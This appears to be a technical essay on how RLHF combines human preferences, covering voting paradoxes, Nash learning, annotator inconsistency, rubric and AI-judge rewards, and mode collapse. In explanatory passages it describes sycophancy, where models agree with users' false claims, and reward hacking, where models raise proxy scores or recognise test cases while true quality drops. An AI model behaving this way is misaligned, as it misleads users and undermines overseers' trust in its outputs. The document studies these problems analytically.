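Two of three people prefer answer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Each person is consistent, but the majorities form a cycle, so whichever answer a model gives, most people would prefer another. All three answers have a Borda score of 0.5, and a Bradley–Terry fit gives them equal scores. No set of scores could represent the cycle, because scores always form a ranking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) counts this as a decisive disadvantage of models that score answers.

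It isn't clear how often majority preferences form a cycle with real answers. If three people rank three answers at random, the chance of a cycle is only about 6%. The chance grows quickly with more answers, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that it approaches certainty as the number of answers increases, provided there are at least three annotators. But the basic version of the proof assumes that every ranking is equally likely, whereas real people agree that a garbled answer is worse than a clear one. A cycle among mediocre answers also does no harm if one good answer beats them all.

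*Beyond Arrow* (2026) looked for cycles in language models' test results, treating measures such as accuracy, running time and answer length as voters. It found at least one cycle in 51 of 57 subjects. This is weak evidence about annotators, because the voters were measures rather than people, and a subject counted if any three measures formed a cycle.

People sometimes take cycles, and the impossibility theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the middle of the twentieth century, to mean that no AI system can follow a group's preferences. Arrow considered methods that turn any possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking. With three or more options, no such method can meet all of these conditions:

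- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranking puts X above Y.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person always gets their way.

Borda voting fails the second condition because removing Z changed the order of X and Y. Majority voting meets all three conditions when it produces a ranking, but it doesn't produce one when majority preferences form a cycle.

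The theorem applies to methods that must handle every possible set of rankings, but some disagreements are easier to resolve. If people disagree only about the ideal length of an answer, and each prefers answers closer to their own ideal, majority preferences can't form a cycle. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that use reliable information about how much people care, because it assumes the method receives only rankings. It doesn't show that all voting rules are equally bad or that people's preferences have nothing in common.

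It does imply that a developer who wants to combine people's rankings into one will have to give something up in some cases. *Differential Voting* (2026) argues that developers should choose deliberately what to give up. It derives training losses that match several voting rules, including Copeland and Kemeny, which picks the ranking that conflicts with the fewest pairwise choices.

### How much benefit can training lose?

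In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how much average benefit people can lose because comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

In this model, each person values every answer somewhere between 0 and 1 and chooses between two answers with some randomness. The chance that a person chooses $a$ over $b$ is $\sigma(\eta(u(a) - u(b)))$, where $u$ is the value to that person and $\eta$ measures how reliably people choose what they value more. With $\eta = 5$, somebody who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99.3% of the time. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves.

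Suppose $\eta = 5$ and 20% of people value answer $a$ at 1 and all other answers at 0. The remaining 80% value $a$ at 0 and the others at 0.1. The average value of $a$ is then 0.20, and that of every other answer is 0.08. The minority almost always chooses $a$, and the majority cares so little that it still chooses $a$ 38% of the time. Overall, $a$ wins half its comparisons, and so does every other answer. If each person makes only one comparison, the data looks like coin flips, and no method can tell that $a$ has the highest average value.

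Some loss is therefore unavoidable with this kind of data. Gölz and colleagues prove how the worst case grows when $\eta$ is large:

| Method | Distortion with no limit on departing from the reference model | Distortion when the model must stay close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least about $\eta/2$ | At least about $\eta/2$ |
| RLHF or DPO | At least about $\eta$, at most of order $\eta^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $\eta$ |
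| Nash learning from human feedback | About $\eta/2$ | About $\eta/2$ |

The exponential figure arises when people mostly compare answers that the model rarely gives. Suppose 97% of people value answer $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.2 and $b$ at 0, while 3% value $b$ at 1 and the others at 0. Again let $\eta = 5$. People choose $a$ over $b$ 71% of the time. But $b$ beats $c$ 3.6% of the time, because the 3% strongly prefer it, while $a$ beats $c$ only 3.2% of the time. If nearly every comparison involves $c$, the fit gives $b$ a higher score than $a$.

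This does no harm if the model can learn to give $c$. But if the reference model almost never writes $c$, the KL penalty keeps it rare, and training mostly moves probability from $a$ to $b$. The average value of $b$ is 0.03, less than a sixth of $a$'s. A developer could create this mismatch between the compared answers and the reference model's own by training a weak model on comparisons of a stronger model's answers. Gölz and colleagues don't determine how badly RLHF can perform when the compared answers come from the reference model itself.

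These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that deployed models come close to them. The same mathematics applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' choices. The top-ranked model may therefore not be the most useful on average.

More information from each person would help. In the coin-flip example, a second comparison from the same person could reveal that some people choose $a$ every time. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what kinds of people there are and what each kind wants. How long someone takes to choose may also show how strongly they feel.

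### Optimising win rates instead of a score

Nash learning from human feedback, the method with the lowest distortion in the table, avoids reducing preferences to one score per answer. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, instead train a preference model that takes two answers and predicts the share of people who would choose the first. Write $P(p_\theta \succ q)$ for the chance that people prefer an answer from the model $p_\theta$ to one from a rival model $q$. The aim is to find

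$$p^* = \arg\max_{p_\theta} \min_{q} P(p_\theta \succ q).$$

One approach describes a game in which two players each choose a model, and the player whose answer people prefer wins. At the Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by switching to a different model, so the equilibrium model has at least a 50% chance of beating any other model.

In the three-person cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, the solution is for the model to give each answer a third of the time. Voting theorists call such a mixture a maximal lottery, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes it as a target for alignment. When there is a Condorcet winner, the model always gives that answer. It would therefore always choose X for the 100 people in the gift example, with or without Z, and 45 of them would get the answer they like least.

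Munos and colleagues argue that mixtures can represent a divided population better than a single score can. Suppose 34% of people share the first person's ranking in the cycle and 33% share each of the others. X now has a slightly higher Borda score than Y or Z, so RLHF without a KL penalty would always give X. If 1% of all people moved from the first group to the second, RLHF would always give Y. Nash learning would give X, Y and Z 34%, 32% and 34% of the time, and these shares would barely change after the move. But an ordinary KL penalty also prevents most of the jump in RLHF. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives the three answers equal probability, RLHF would give X only about 38% of the time.

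The guarantee on distortion follows from the equilibrium, in which people choose the model's answers at least as often as any rival's, including the rival with the highest average value. People's choices reflect how much they value answers, if imperfectly, so the model's average value can't be too far below that rival's. With $\eta = 5$, that value is at least 39% of the best achievable. The same bound holds with a KL penalty, as long as we compare the model only with others that stay equally close to the reference model.

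Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximising a score. Some standard methods for solving games use an average of all past strategies as the opponent, which would mean storing many copies of a large language model. Munos and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm called Nash-MD, in which the model competes against a blend of itself and the reference model. Each step raises the probability of answers that tend to beat the blend's.

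After $T$ steps, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the model is provably at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$, where $\tau$ is the weight of the KL penalty. With $\tau = 0.1$, it takes about 8,000 steps to bring this bound down to 0.1. But the proof assumes that the algorithm can adjust the probability of every answer separately, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

Judging also takes more work, because comparing every pair of 25 answers requires 300 judgements, while a reward model can rank them with 25 scores. Adding near copies of an answer can also change the equilibrium, although adding exact copies doesn't.

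Munos and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best version of Nash-MD beat an RLHF model 60% of the time. A version that competed only against the reference model in training beat the RLHF model 15% of the time, so the choice of opponent matters a great deal. The researchers warn that the comparison between Nash learning and RLHF was not fair, because the preference model and the reward model may have differed in quality. The test also can't show whether Nash learning does better for people who disagree, because it relied on one language model's judgements of Reddit summaries.

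## Do people's choices track quality, and do written criteria do better?

A Borda count, a majority vote and Nash learning combine people's choices in different ways, but none of them helps if those choices don't reflect quality. Annotators may have no settled preference and pick an answer only because the task requires it, or they may consistently prefer something other than quality, such as length or agreement with the user.

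Random picks tend to cancel out over many labels, but if annotators share a bias, more labels only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

### Choosing without a preference

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many of them apparently had no opinion and answered anyway. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that preference data has the same problem, and divides annotators' responses into four types.

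To see how often each type occurs, they searched the PRISM dataset for participants who had rated exactly the same answer more than once. In 44 cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

| Type of response | What lies behind it | Example | Share of the 44 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion | A routine reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 from one person | 57% |
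| Constructed preference | An opinion formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 and 54 | 32% |
| Measurement artifact | A misread task or scale | A reply that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 | 9% |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though it may waver | A reply agreeing with a political judgement got 63 and 85 | 2% |

The last column covers only ratings that had already proved inconsistent, so the 2% is not the share of all preferences that are genuine. The researchers also had to judge each person's reasons from the content, assuming, for instance, that a greeting gives people little to have a preference about.

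The second test used *PluriHarms* (2026), a set of 150 prompts that 100 people each rated for harmfulness. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 71% of cases, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, but in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

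Both tests used ratings, whereas reward models usually learn from choices between two answers. Someone might rate the same greeting anywhere from 10 to 100 and still consistently prefer it to a rude reply, since a generous mood could raise both ratings.

But choices don't necessarily reveal a settled preference either. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

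### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent ratings leaned in one direction, so a developer could not simply average the errors away. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

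The 18.6% figure may combine two counts from the paper's appendix or refer to a smaller set of prompts. The appendix reports 17 changed verdicts when only the consistent half votes, which would be 11% of the 150 prompts, and another 11 when only the inconsistent half votes.

The measure of inconsistency is also debatable. It divides the variation in a person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variation in their ratings across randomly chosen prompts. But *PluriHarms* deliberately includes prompts at every level of harm. An annotator who rates a worried parent's question about self-harm as less harmful than a request for instructions will therefore look less consistent than one who rates every mention of the subject as harmful. This might explain part of the 13-point difference.

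The researchers leave open whether removing these annotators would improve a reward model. They also concede that many preference tasks probably reveal stable preferences, particularly when one answer is clearly better. They are mainly concerned about unfamiliar or value-laden questions, such as whether an answer is politically neutral.

Showing annotators some items twice is a fairly cheap way to check whether they answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of a 10,000-rating task would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. But an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting", when the developer meant "informative", would still pass this test.

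### Liking longer answers

Length bias is the easiest to measure, and it seems modest when people judge. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that preferred answers were slightly longer than rejected ones, but that the two couldn't be reliably distinguished by length alone. In *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese preference data, annotators tended to favour the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large.

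A reward model can exaggerate people's preference for length. When Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward model on small edits that improved a summary, it did worse on edits that also made the summary shorter. People preferred these shorter versions 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored them higher only 62.6% of the time. It had apparently learned to treat length as a sign of quality more often than its annotators did.

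People's preference for longer answers is not entirely a mistake. A legal memo that deals with exceptions has to be longer than one that ignores them.

### Agreeing with the user

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it goes along with a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Perez and colleagues found that sycophancy tended to increase with model size. Sharma and colleagues found it in several commercial assistants and showed that people in existing preference data were more likely to choose answers that matched a user's views.

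More recent work suggests that the bias in the data is small and uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. If a user correctly says that the Earth orbits the Sun, there's nothing wrong with preferring the answer that agrees.

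Still, a small bias in the data can become a large one in the model. Let $s(y)$ be 1 if an answer agrees with a user's false claim and 0 if it doesn't. If we differentiate the share of agreeing answers in RLHF's training target, $p^* \propto p_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$, with respect to $1/\beta$, we get

$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}[s(y)] = \operatorname{Cov}_{y \sim p^*}\big(s(y), r(x, y)\big).$$

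Therefore, if agreeing answers score higher on average than the others, agreement becomes more common as the KL penalty weakens. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves similarly that sycophancy increases if sycophantic answers are over-represented among the reference model's high-scoring answers.

Suppose the reference model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and annotators choose the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. This multiplies the odds of agreement in the target by $1.5^{1/\beta}$, so the model agrees 39% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 96% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$.

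By the same calculation, if annotators chose the agreeing answer only 40% of the time, the share would fall below 1% with $\beta = 0.1$. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore cautions that RLHF can increase or decrease sycophancy, depending on the bias in the comparisons.

### When the score rises and the answers get worse

These calculations assume that the reward model predicts people's choices correctly. A real reward model also makes its own errors, and training tends to produce answers whose scores are too high, because the objective rewards a high score even when it is undeserved.

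Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimize summaries against an early version of their reward model. They trained models with different KL penalties, and annotators compared each model's summaries with those written by the people who wrote the posts. With light training, people liked the summaries more. As the penalty weakened, the reward model predicted further improvement, but people liked the summaries less, and eventually higher scores went with summaries that people considered worse.

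This is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking. It also happened when the researchers selected summaries by ROUGE score, but quality then peaked sooner and at a much lower level.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of how this can happen. A model gives each of two ordinary answers 49% of the time and an odd third answer 2% of the time. The answers' true quality scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, in that order. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature. To keep the sums simple, suppose the third answer scores 1 on that feature and the other two score 0. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer gets the highest reward.

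| Model | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| $\beta = 0.02$ | 14% | Under 0.01% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, training mostly replaces the second answer with the first, which really is better. Once the second answer is almost gone, training can increase the reward only by giving the third answer more often. The average reward rises in every row, so a developer who watched only that number would not notice a problem.

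Later work found the same pattern more generally. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes experiments by Gao and colleagues, who replaced annotators with a fixed "gold" reward model so they could measure the true reward exactly. As the KL divergence $K$ from the starting model increased, the true reward first rose roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$ and then fell. The experiments show how errors in one model affect another, but they did not measure human judgement.

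DPO and similar methods don't use a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), models trained this way get worse as they move further from the reference model, sometimes before finishing one pass through the data.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the reward's accuracy matters most among the highest-scoring answers. This fits the example above, where the reward ranks the two ordinary answers correctly. Those two make up 98% of the reference model's output, so a test on typical answers would make the reward look reliable.

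### Expert judges and clearer instructions

One response is to improve the choices themselves. An annotator may mistake a confident tone for knowledge or miss an error. In the earlier example of a toddler's medicine, suppose 70% of annotators miss the misplaced decimal point and choose the overdose because it is easier to read. If the reference model gives the two answers equally often and $\beta = 0.25$, the trained model will recommend the overdose 97% of the time. Using pharmacists as annotators could help, since they would be more likely to notice the error.

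Clinicians' choices are encouraging in some ways. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians, who chose between medical answers without knowing which model wrote them. In 5,168 of them, the same clinician also graded both answers on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness.

| Criterion | Chosen answer graded worse | The two graded equal | Chosen answer graded better |
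|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 36.9% | 61.0% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 4.0% | 41.3% | 54.7% |

Clinicians therefore seldom chose an answer they considered less safe or less accurate. The uncertainty figures also give little sign that they knowingly preferred overconfident answers.

Elhassan and colleagues are more pessimistic. They emphasise that in 19.8% of the comparisons, the chosen answer had no advantage on any safety criterion. But that figure includes pairs the clinician graded as equally safe, where it was reasonable to choose the clearer answer.

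The researchers also found that length, clarity and completeness predicted choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. They call the first three "surface" features, but completeness is more than that in medicine, where leaving out a warning sign could be dangerous. Preferred answers were longer, as they were with other annotators.

The study can't show how often clinicians miss errors, because a confident tone that hid a mistake from a clinician would probably have affected both the choice and the grades.

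The rankings of whole models are a stronger warning, because they show that a model can rank high and still have many failures. The model that clinicians preferred most received failing grades for harmlessness 18.0% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the model in second place. The models answered different mixes of questions, so these rates aren't a fair test of which is safer.

Instructions can make annotators less likely to overlook one quality of an answer because of another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking annotators separately whether an answer is accurate, complete and clear, telling them which quality matters most, and letting them say they can't judge. Elhassan and colleagues went further and reversed any choice where the clinician had graded the rejected answer as safer or more accurate, which changed the ranking of the models.

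People still make every judgement under this approach, but whoever decides that accuracy overrides overall preference makes part of the choice for them.

### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric turns those separate questions into the reward itself. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a language model to write between 7 and 20 criteria for each prompt. During training, another language model acts as a judge and checks each new answer against the criteria. One version of the reward is

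$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. The researchers gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and the avoidance of a common pitfall 0.9.

Here is a short rubric for the user who asks whether it's safe to take a second sleeping tablet.

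| Criterion | Weight | "Yes, that's fine." | A long, careful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which tablet it is | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Is brief | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids approving a dose without knowing the tablet | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.10 | 0.90 |

This rubric makes explicit how to trade brevity against caution, which the job interview demonstration could not show a model. Someone who disagrees can point to the weight they would change.

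In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 medical prompts and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a benchmark that grades answers against criteria written by doctors.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI judge gives an overall mark | 23.9% |
| AI judge gives an overall mark by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
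| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Imitating the experts did worst, which is further evidence that a model can learn more from good answers when they help define a standard than when it simply copies them. A model could also write rubrics about as well as people, as long as it had a reference answer. In a larger experiment, the best rubric method achieved a relative improvement of up to 31% over an AI judge's overall mark.

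However, the benchmark also grades answers with rubrics, so it favours models trained on them. The same AI judge, GPT-4o mini, provided the rewards in training and graded the results, so the model may have learned some of that judge's quirks. A gain of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, is less open to these objections. None of the methods in the table used a reward model trained on human preferences, so the experiment doesn't show that rubrics are better than comparisons.

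With written criteria, people mostly judge what a good answer must contain instead of choosing between answers. They express this judgement in the criteria themselves or in reference answers that a model uses to write the criteria. Rubrics that used the same general criteria for every prompt did worse, so a person or a model has to decide what a good answer must contain for each prompt.

### Lawyers compare both methods

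*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics against comparisons more directly. In the study, 51 practising lawyers judged answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for a client or revising a clause in a contract. A language model had written the answers to each task, with instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate. Each lawyer compared answers for some tasks and used a detailed rubric, written by other legal experts, for the rest.

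When lawyers compared two answers, they preferred the one with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. The rubric gave that answer the higher score only 54.2% of the time, with ties counting as half. Comparisons were also faster, with a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7.

One reason was that answers of different intended quality got the same number of points on about three-quarters of the rubrics' criteria. The lawyers may have recognised something that the rubrics did not include, such as strategic judgement.

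The lawyers may also have been rewarding length, since the better answers were usually longer. The researchers asked some of them to judge 300 more pairs in which the weaker answer was now the longer one, and estimated that length accounted for about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance. Without it, their success rate would be roughly 56%, not far above the rubric's 54.2%. But this adjustment is probably unfair to comparisons, because some of the extra length contained better legal analysis and the rubric's figure was not adjusted for length.

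The study's results also depend on its definition of an "excellent" answer, which was one that a model had tried to make excellent. When GPT-5.4 compared these answers with "good" ones, it preferred them only 69 times out of 100. The results are good evidence that an expert's rubric can miss differences that experts notice, but weaker evidence that comparisons measure legal quality well.

Developers can combine comparison with written criteria. In *Chasing the Tail*, a language model compares two strong answers, identifies what distinguishes them and adds it to the rubric. Repeating this with progressively better ones makes the rubric more precise for the highest-scoring answers, where over-optimisation does the most damage. Each comparison produces a written criterion that people can read and correct.

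### AI judges with written principles

Writing criteria for every prompt takes work, so some developers write general principles instead. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares answers according to principles such as avoiding harm. Its choices replace some of the annotators' choices in training a reward model.

This makes judgements easy to collect and the standard public, but it doesn't settle what the principles mean. Almost everyone agrees that an AI should be honest and respect people's autonomy. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that such agreement may be another non-attitude, because people endorse abstract principles they have never had to apply. Principles also have to be interpreted when they conflict, and here the model interprets them.

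AI judges have biases of their own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measured how they ranked medical answers and graded them against a rubric. Among answers to the same question, doubling an answer's length improved its rank by 1.31 places and its rubric score by 0.59 points. The judges therefore still favoured long answers when they used written criteria, although some of those answers may have deserved their scores.

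More specific criteria seem to help. Gunjal and colleagues gave AI judges pairs of answers, one approved by a practitioner and the other a deliberately altered version of it. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had a rubric, and the smallest judges improved most.

The lawyers' data is less reassuring. Yang and colleagues compared how GPT-5.4 and the lawyers ordered the three levels of quality within each task. The average rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, was 0.38 when both used comparisons and 0.20 when both used the rubric. A smaller version of the model reached 0.61 on comparisons, so a more capable judge doesn't necessarily agree more with the experts.

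An AI judge can make the individual decisions in place of people, but people still write the principles it follows. Developers also usually decide whether to trust the judge by comparing its choices with people's. If those people prefer longer answers or have no settled preference, the judge can agree with them and still be wrong about quality.

### Answers that a program can check

Some tasks need no judge because a program can check the answer. It can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run a piece of code on test cases, and give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training a model on these rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Gunjal and colleagues describe it as a rubric with a single criterion.

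During training, the model usually attempts the same problem several times. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25. A common algorithm raises the probability of the correct attempts, which are 0.75 above the average, and lowers the probability of the others, which are 0.25 below it. An answer's length, tone and agreement with the user don't affect its reward.

If all 16 attempts fail, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 1.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 16.

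An automatic check can also reward too little or too much. A program that checks only the final number gives full marks to a solution in which two mistakes cancel out. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that adds a rubric to penalise such reasoning, and a study in which automatic checks and rubrics together did better than either alone.

Over-optimisation remains possible because a test suite is only a stand-in for what the developer wants. A program could pass every test by recognising the test cases. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) cites evidence of reward hacking, or of weaknesses that would allow it, in automated benchmarks, AI judges and rubrics, as well as in RLHF.

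Automatic checks come closest to replacing human judgement, but only for the part of an answer they cover. People still have to choose the problems, write the tests and decide that passing them is what matters. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that the method depends on a verifiable correct answer, which a birthday poem, for example, doesn't have.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that verifiable rewards and AI-generated feedback could make human preference data less important in future. They think it remains central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation, where people disagree most about what a correct answer would be.

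## Should a model give one best answer at all?

No program can check an answer to "Should the city expand car-free streets?" Suppose a model can answer either for or against expansion, and the reference model gives each answer half the time. If 51% of people prefer the answer for expansion, the Bradley–Terry model puts that answer's score $\ln(51/49) = 0.04$ above the other's. The training target then multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^{0.04/\beta}$.

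| $\beta$ | Odds of the answer in favour | Share of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 to 1 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.02 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.01 | 55 to 1 | 98% |

A 51% majority has a modest effect when $\beta = 0.1$, the common default for DPO. But a developer has to estimate the majority from a sample. If people are evenly divided and 100 of them vote, one of the answers will get at least 55 votes about 37% of the time. A 55% majority is enough to make one answer dominate at this $\beta$, so the model can learn to favor it strongly because of chance in the sample.

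Someone who asks only once may not lose anything by this. They get the answer they prefer 51% of the time from a model that nearly always gives the favourite ($\beta = 0.01$), and 50% of the time from one that gives the answers in proportion to their support. People lose out when they ask more than once or read each other's answers. In five attempts, a user has a 94% chance of seeing both answers from the proportional model, but only a 9% chance from the model with $\beta = 0.01$. If thousands of residents consult the second model before a public meeting, nearly all of them will get the same answer.

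### How alike are models' answers?

Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse, because the answers bunch around the most probable one, the mode. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for it in more than 70 models. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and had it answer each one 50 times. To compare two answers, they turned each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum.

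When one model answered the same request several times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two Qwen models wrote the same nine words, beginning "Empower Your Journey".

Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request share a subject and much of their vocabulary. When they sorted answers by the idea each one expressed, answers to the same request with different ideas still had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of such pairs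 exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect is real but smaller than the original comparison suggests.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. The answers seemed to form two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". But when Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, they found the river in 90% and weaving in only 3%. One metaphor dominated rather than two, so the answers still showed little variety.

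However, people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody has measured how often they would do so if given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but they suspected that most of the "human" answers came from language models.

### Where the variety goes

These comparisons of finished models don't show which stage of training made the answers alike. The developers of the open model Olmo 3 released a copy after every stage, which let Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) examine each one separately in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured variety by the average distance between the answers' embeddings.

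Olmo 3 Think reasons at length before it answers, while Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. The RL-Zero versions go straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The table gives changes as percentages of the pretrained model's variety.

| Version | Change after SFT | Change after DPO | Change after reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
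| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | No SFT | No DPO | −7% | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came during SFT, before the models had learned from any comparisons. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrations, which came from only two other language models for Think and from a wider mixture for Instruct. This fits the SFT loss function, which is lowest when a model reproduces the mixture it was shown, however narrow. The two versions are not fully independent, though, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model and recovered some of the variety Think had lost.

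Preference training often narrows a model's answers, but it isn't always the main cause. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can end up with more variety than the target data, depending on the model and dataset.

### Do annotators favour familiar text?

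Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that preference training narrows answers because annotators like text that feels familiar. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before and to trust text that is easy to read. If so, a reward model will learn a mixture of quality and familiarity:

$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + \alpha \ln p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x),$$

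where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real merit, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon(x)$ is noise. The probability that the reference model gives an answer stands in for how familiar it is. Putting this reward into the training target gives

$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x, y)/\beta}.$$

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so familiarity decides between them. Suppose the reference model compares time to a river in 60% of its answers, to a thief in 30% and to a candle in 10%, and the three metaphors have equal merit. With $\alpha = 0.1$, people would choose the river over the thief only 52% of the time. But with $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 2, so the shares become 78%, 20% and 2%, the same as if the reference model were sampled at a temperature of 0.5.

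To test for the bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from the HelpSteer dataset in which raters had judged both answers equally correct. Raters still tended to give a higher helpfulness score to the answer that a pretrained model assigned a higher probability. The estimates of $\alpha$ with two pretrained models were 0.57 and 0.65, both clearly above zero.

Equally correct answers can still differ in other ways. Familiar text may be clearer or better organised, in which case the raters had good reason to find it more helpful. The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula for the target, because they are based on an answer's average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

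There is also some evidence against familiarity as the main cause. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two small open model families through training. The trained models' stories were 7% to 9% more predictable per token than the pretrained model's in one family and 24% to 25% more predictable in the other. Almost all of the change came during SFT. The same models also judged pairs of stories. Training did not raise any judge's preference for the more predictable story by even one percentage point, although an increase of about five points is still possible for the pairs that differed most. If preference data had taught the models that familiar writing is better, we might expect a larger change. But these judges were models, so the result is only indirect evidence about annotators.

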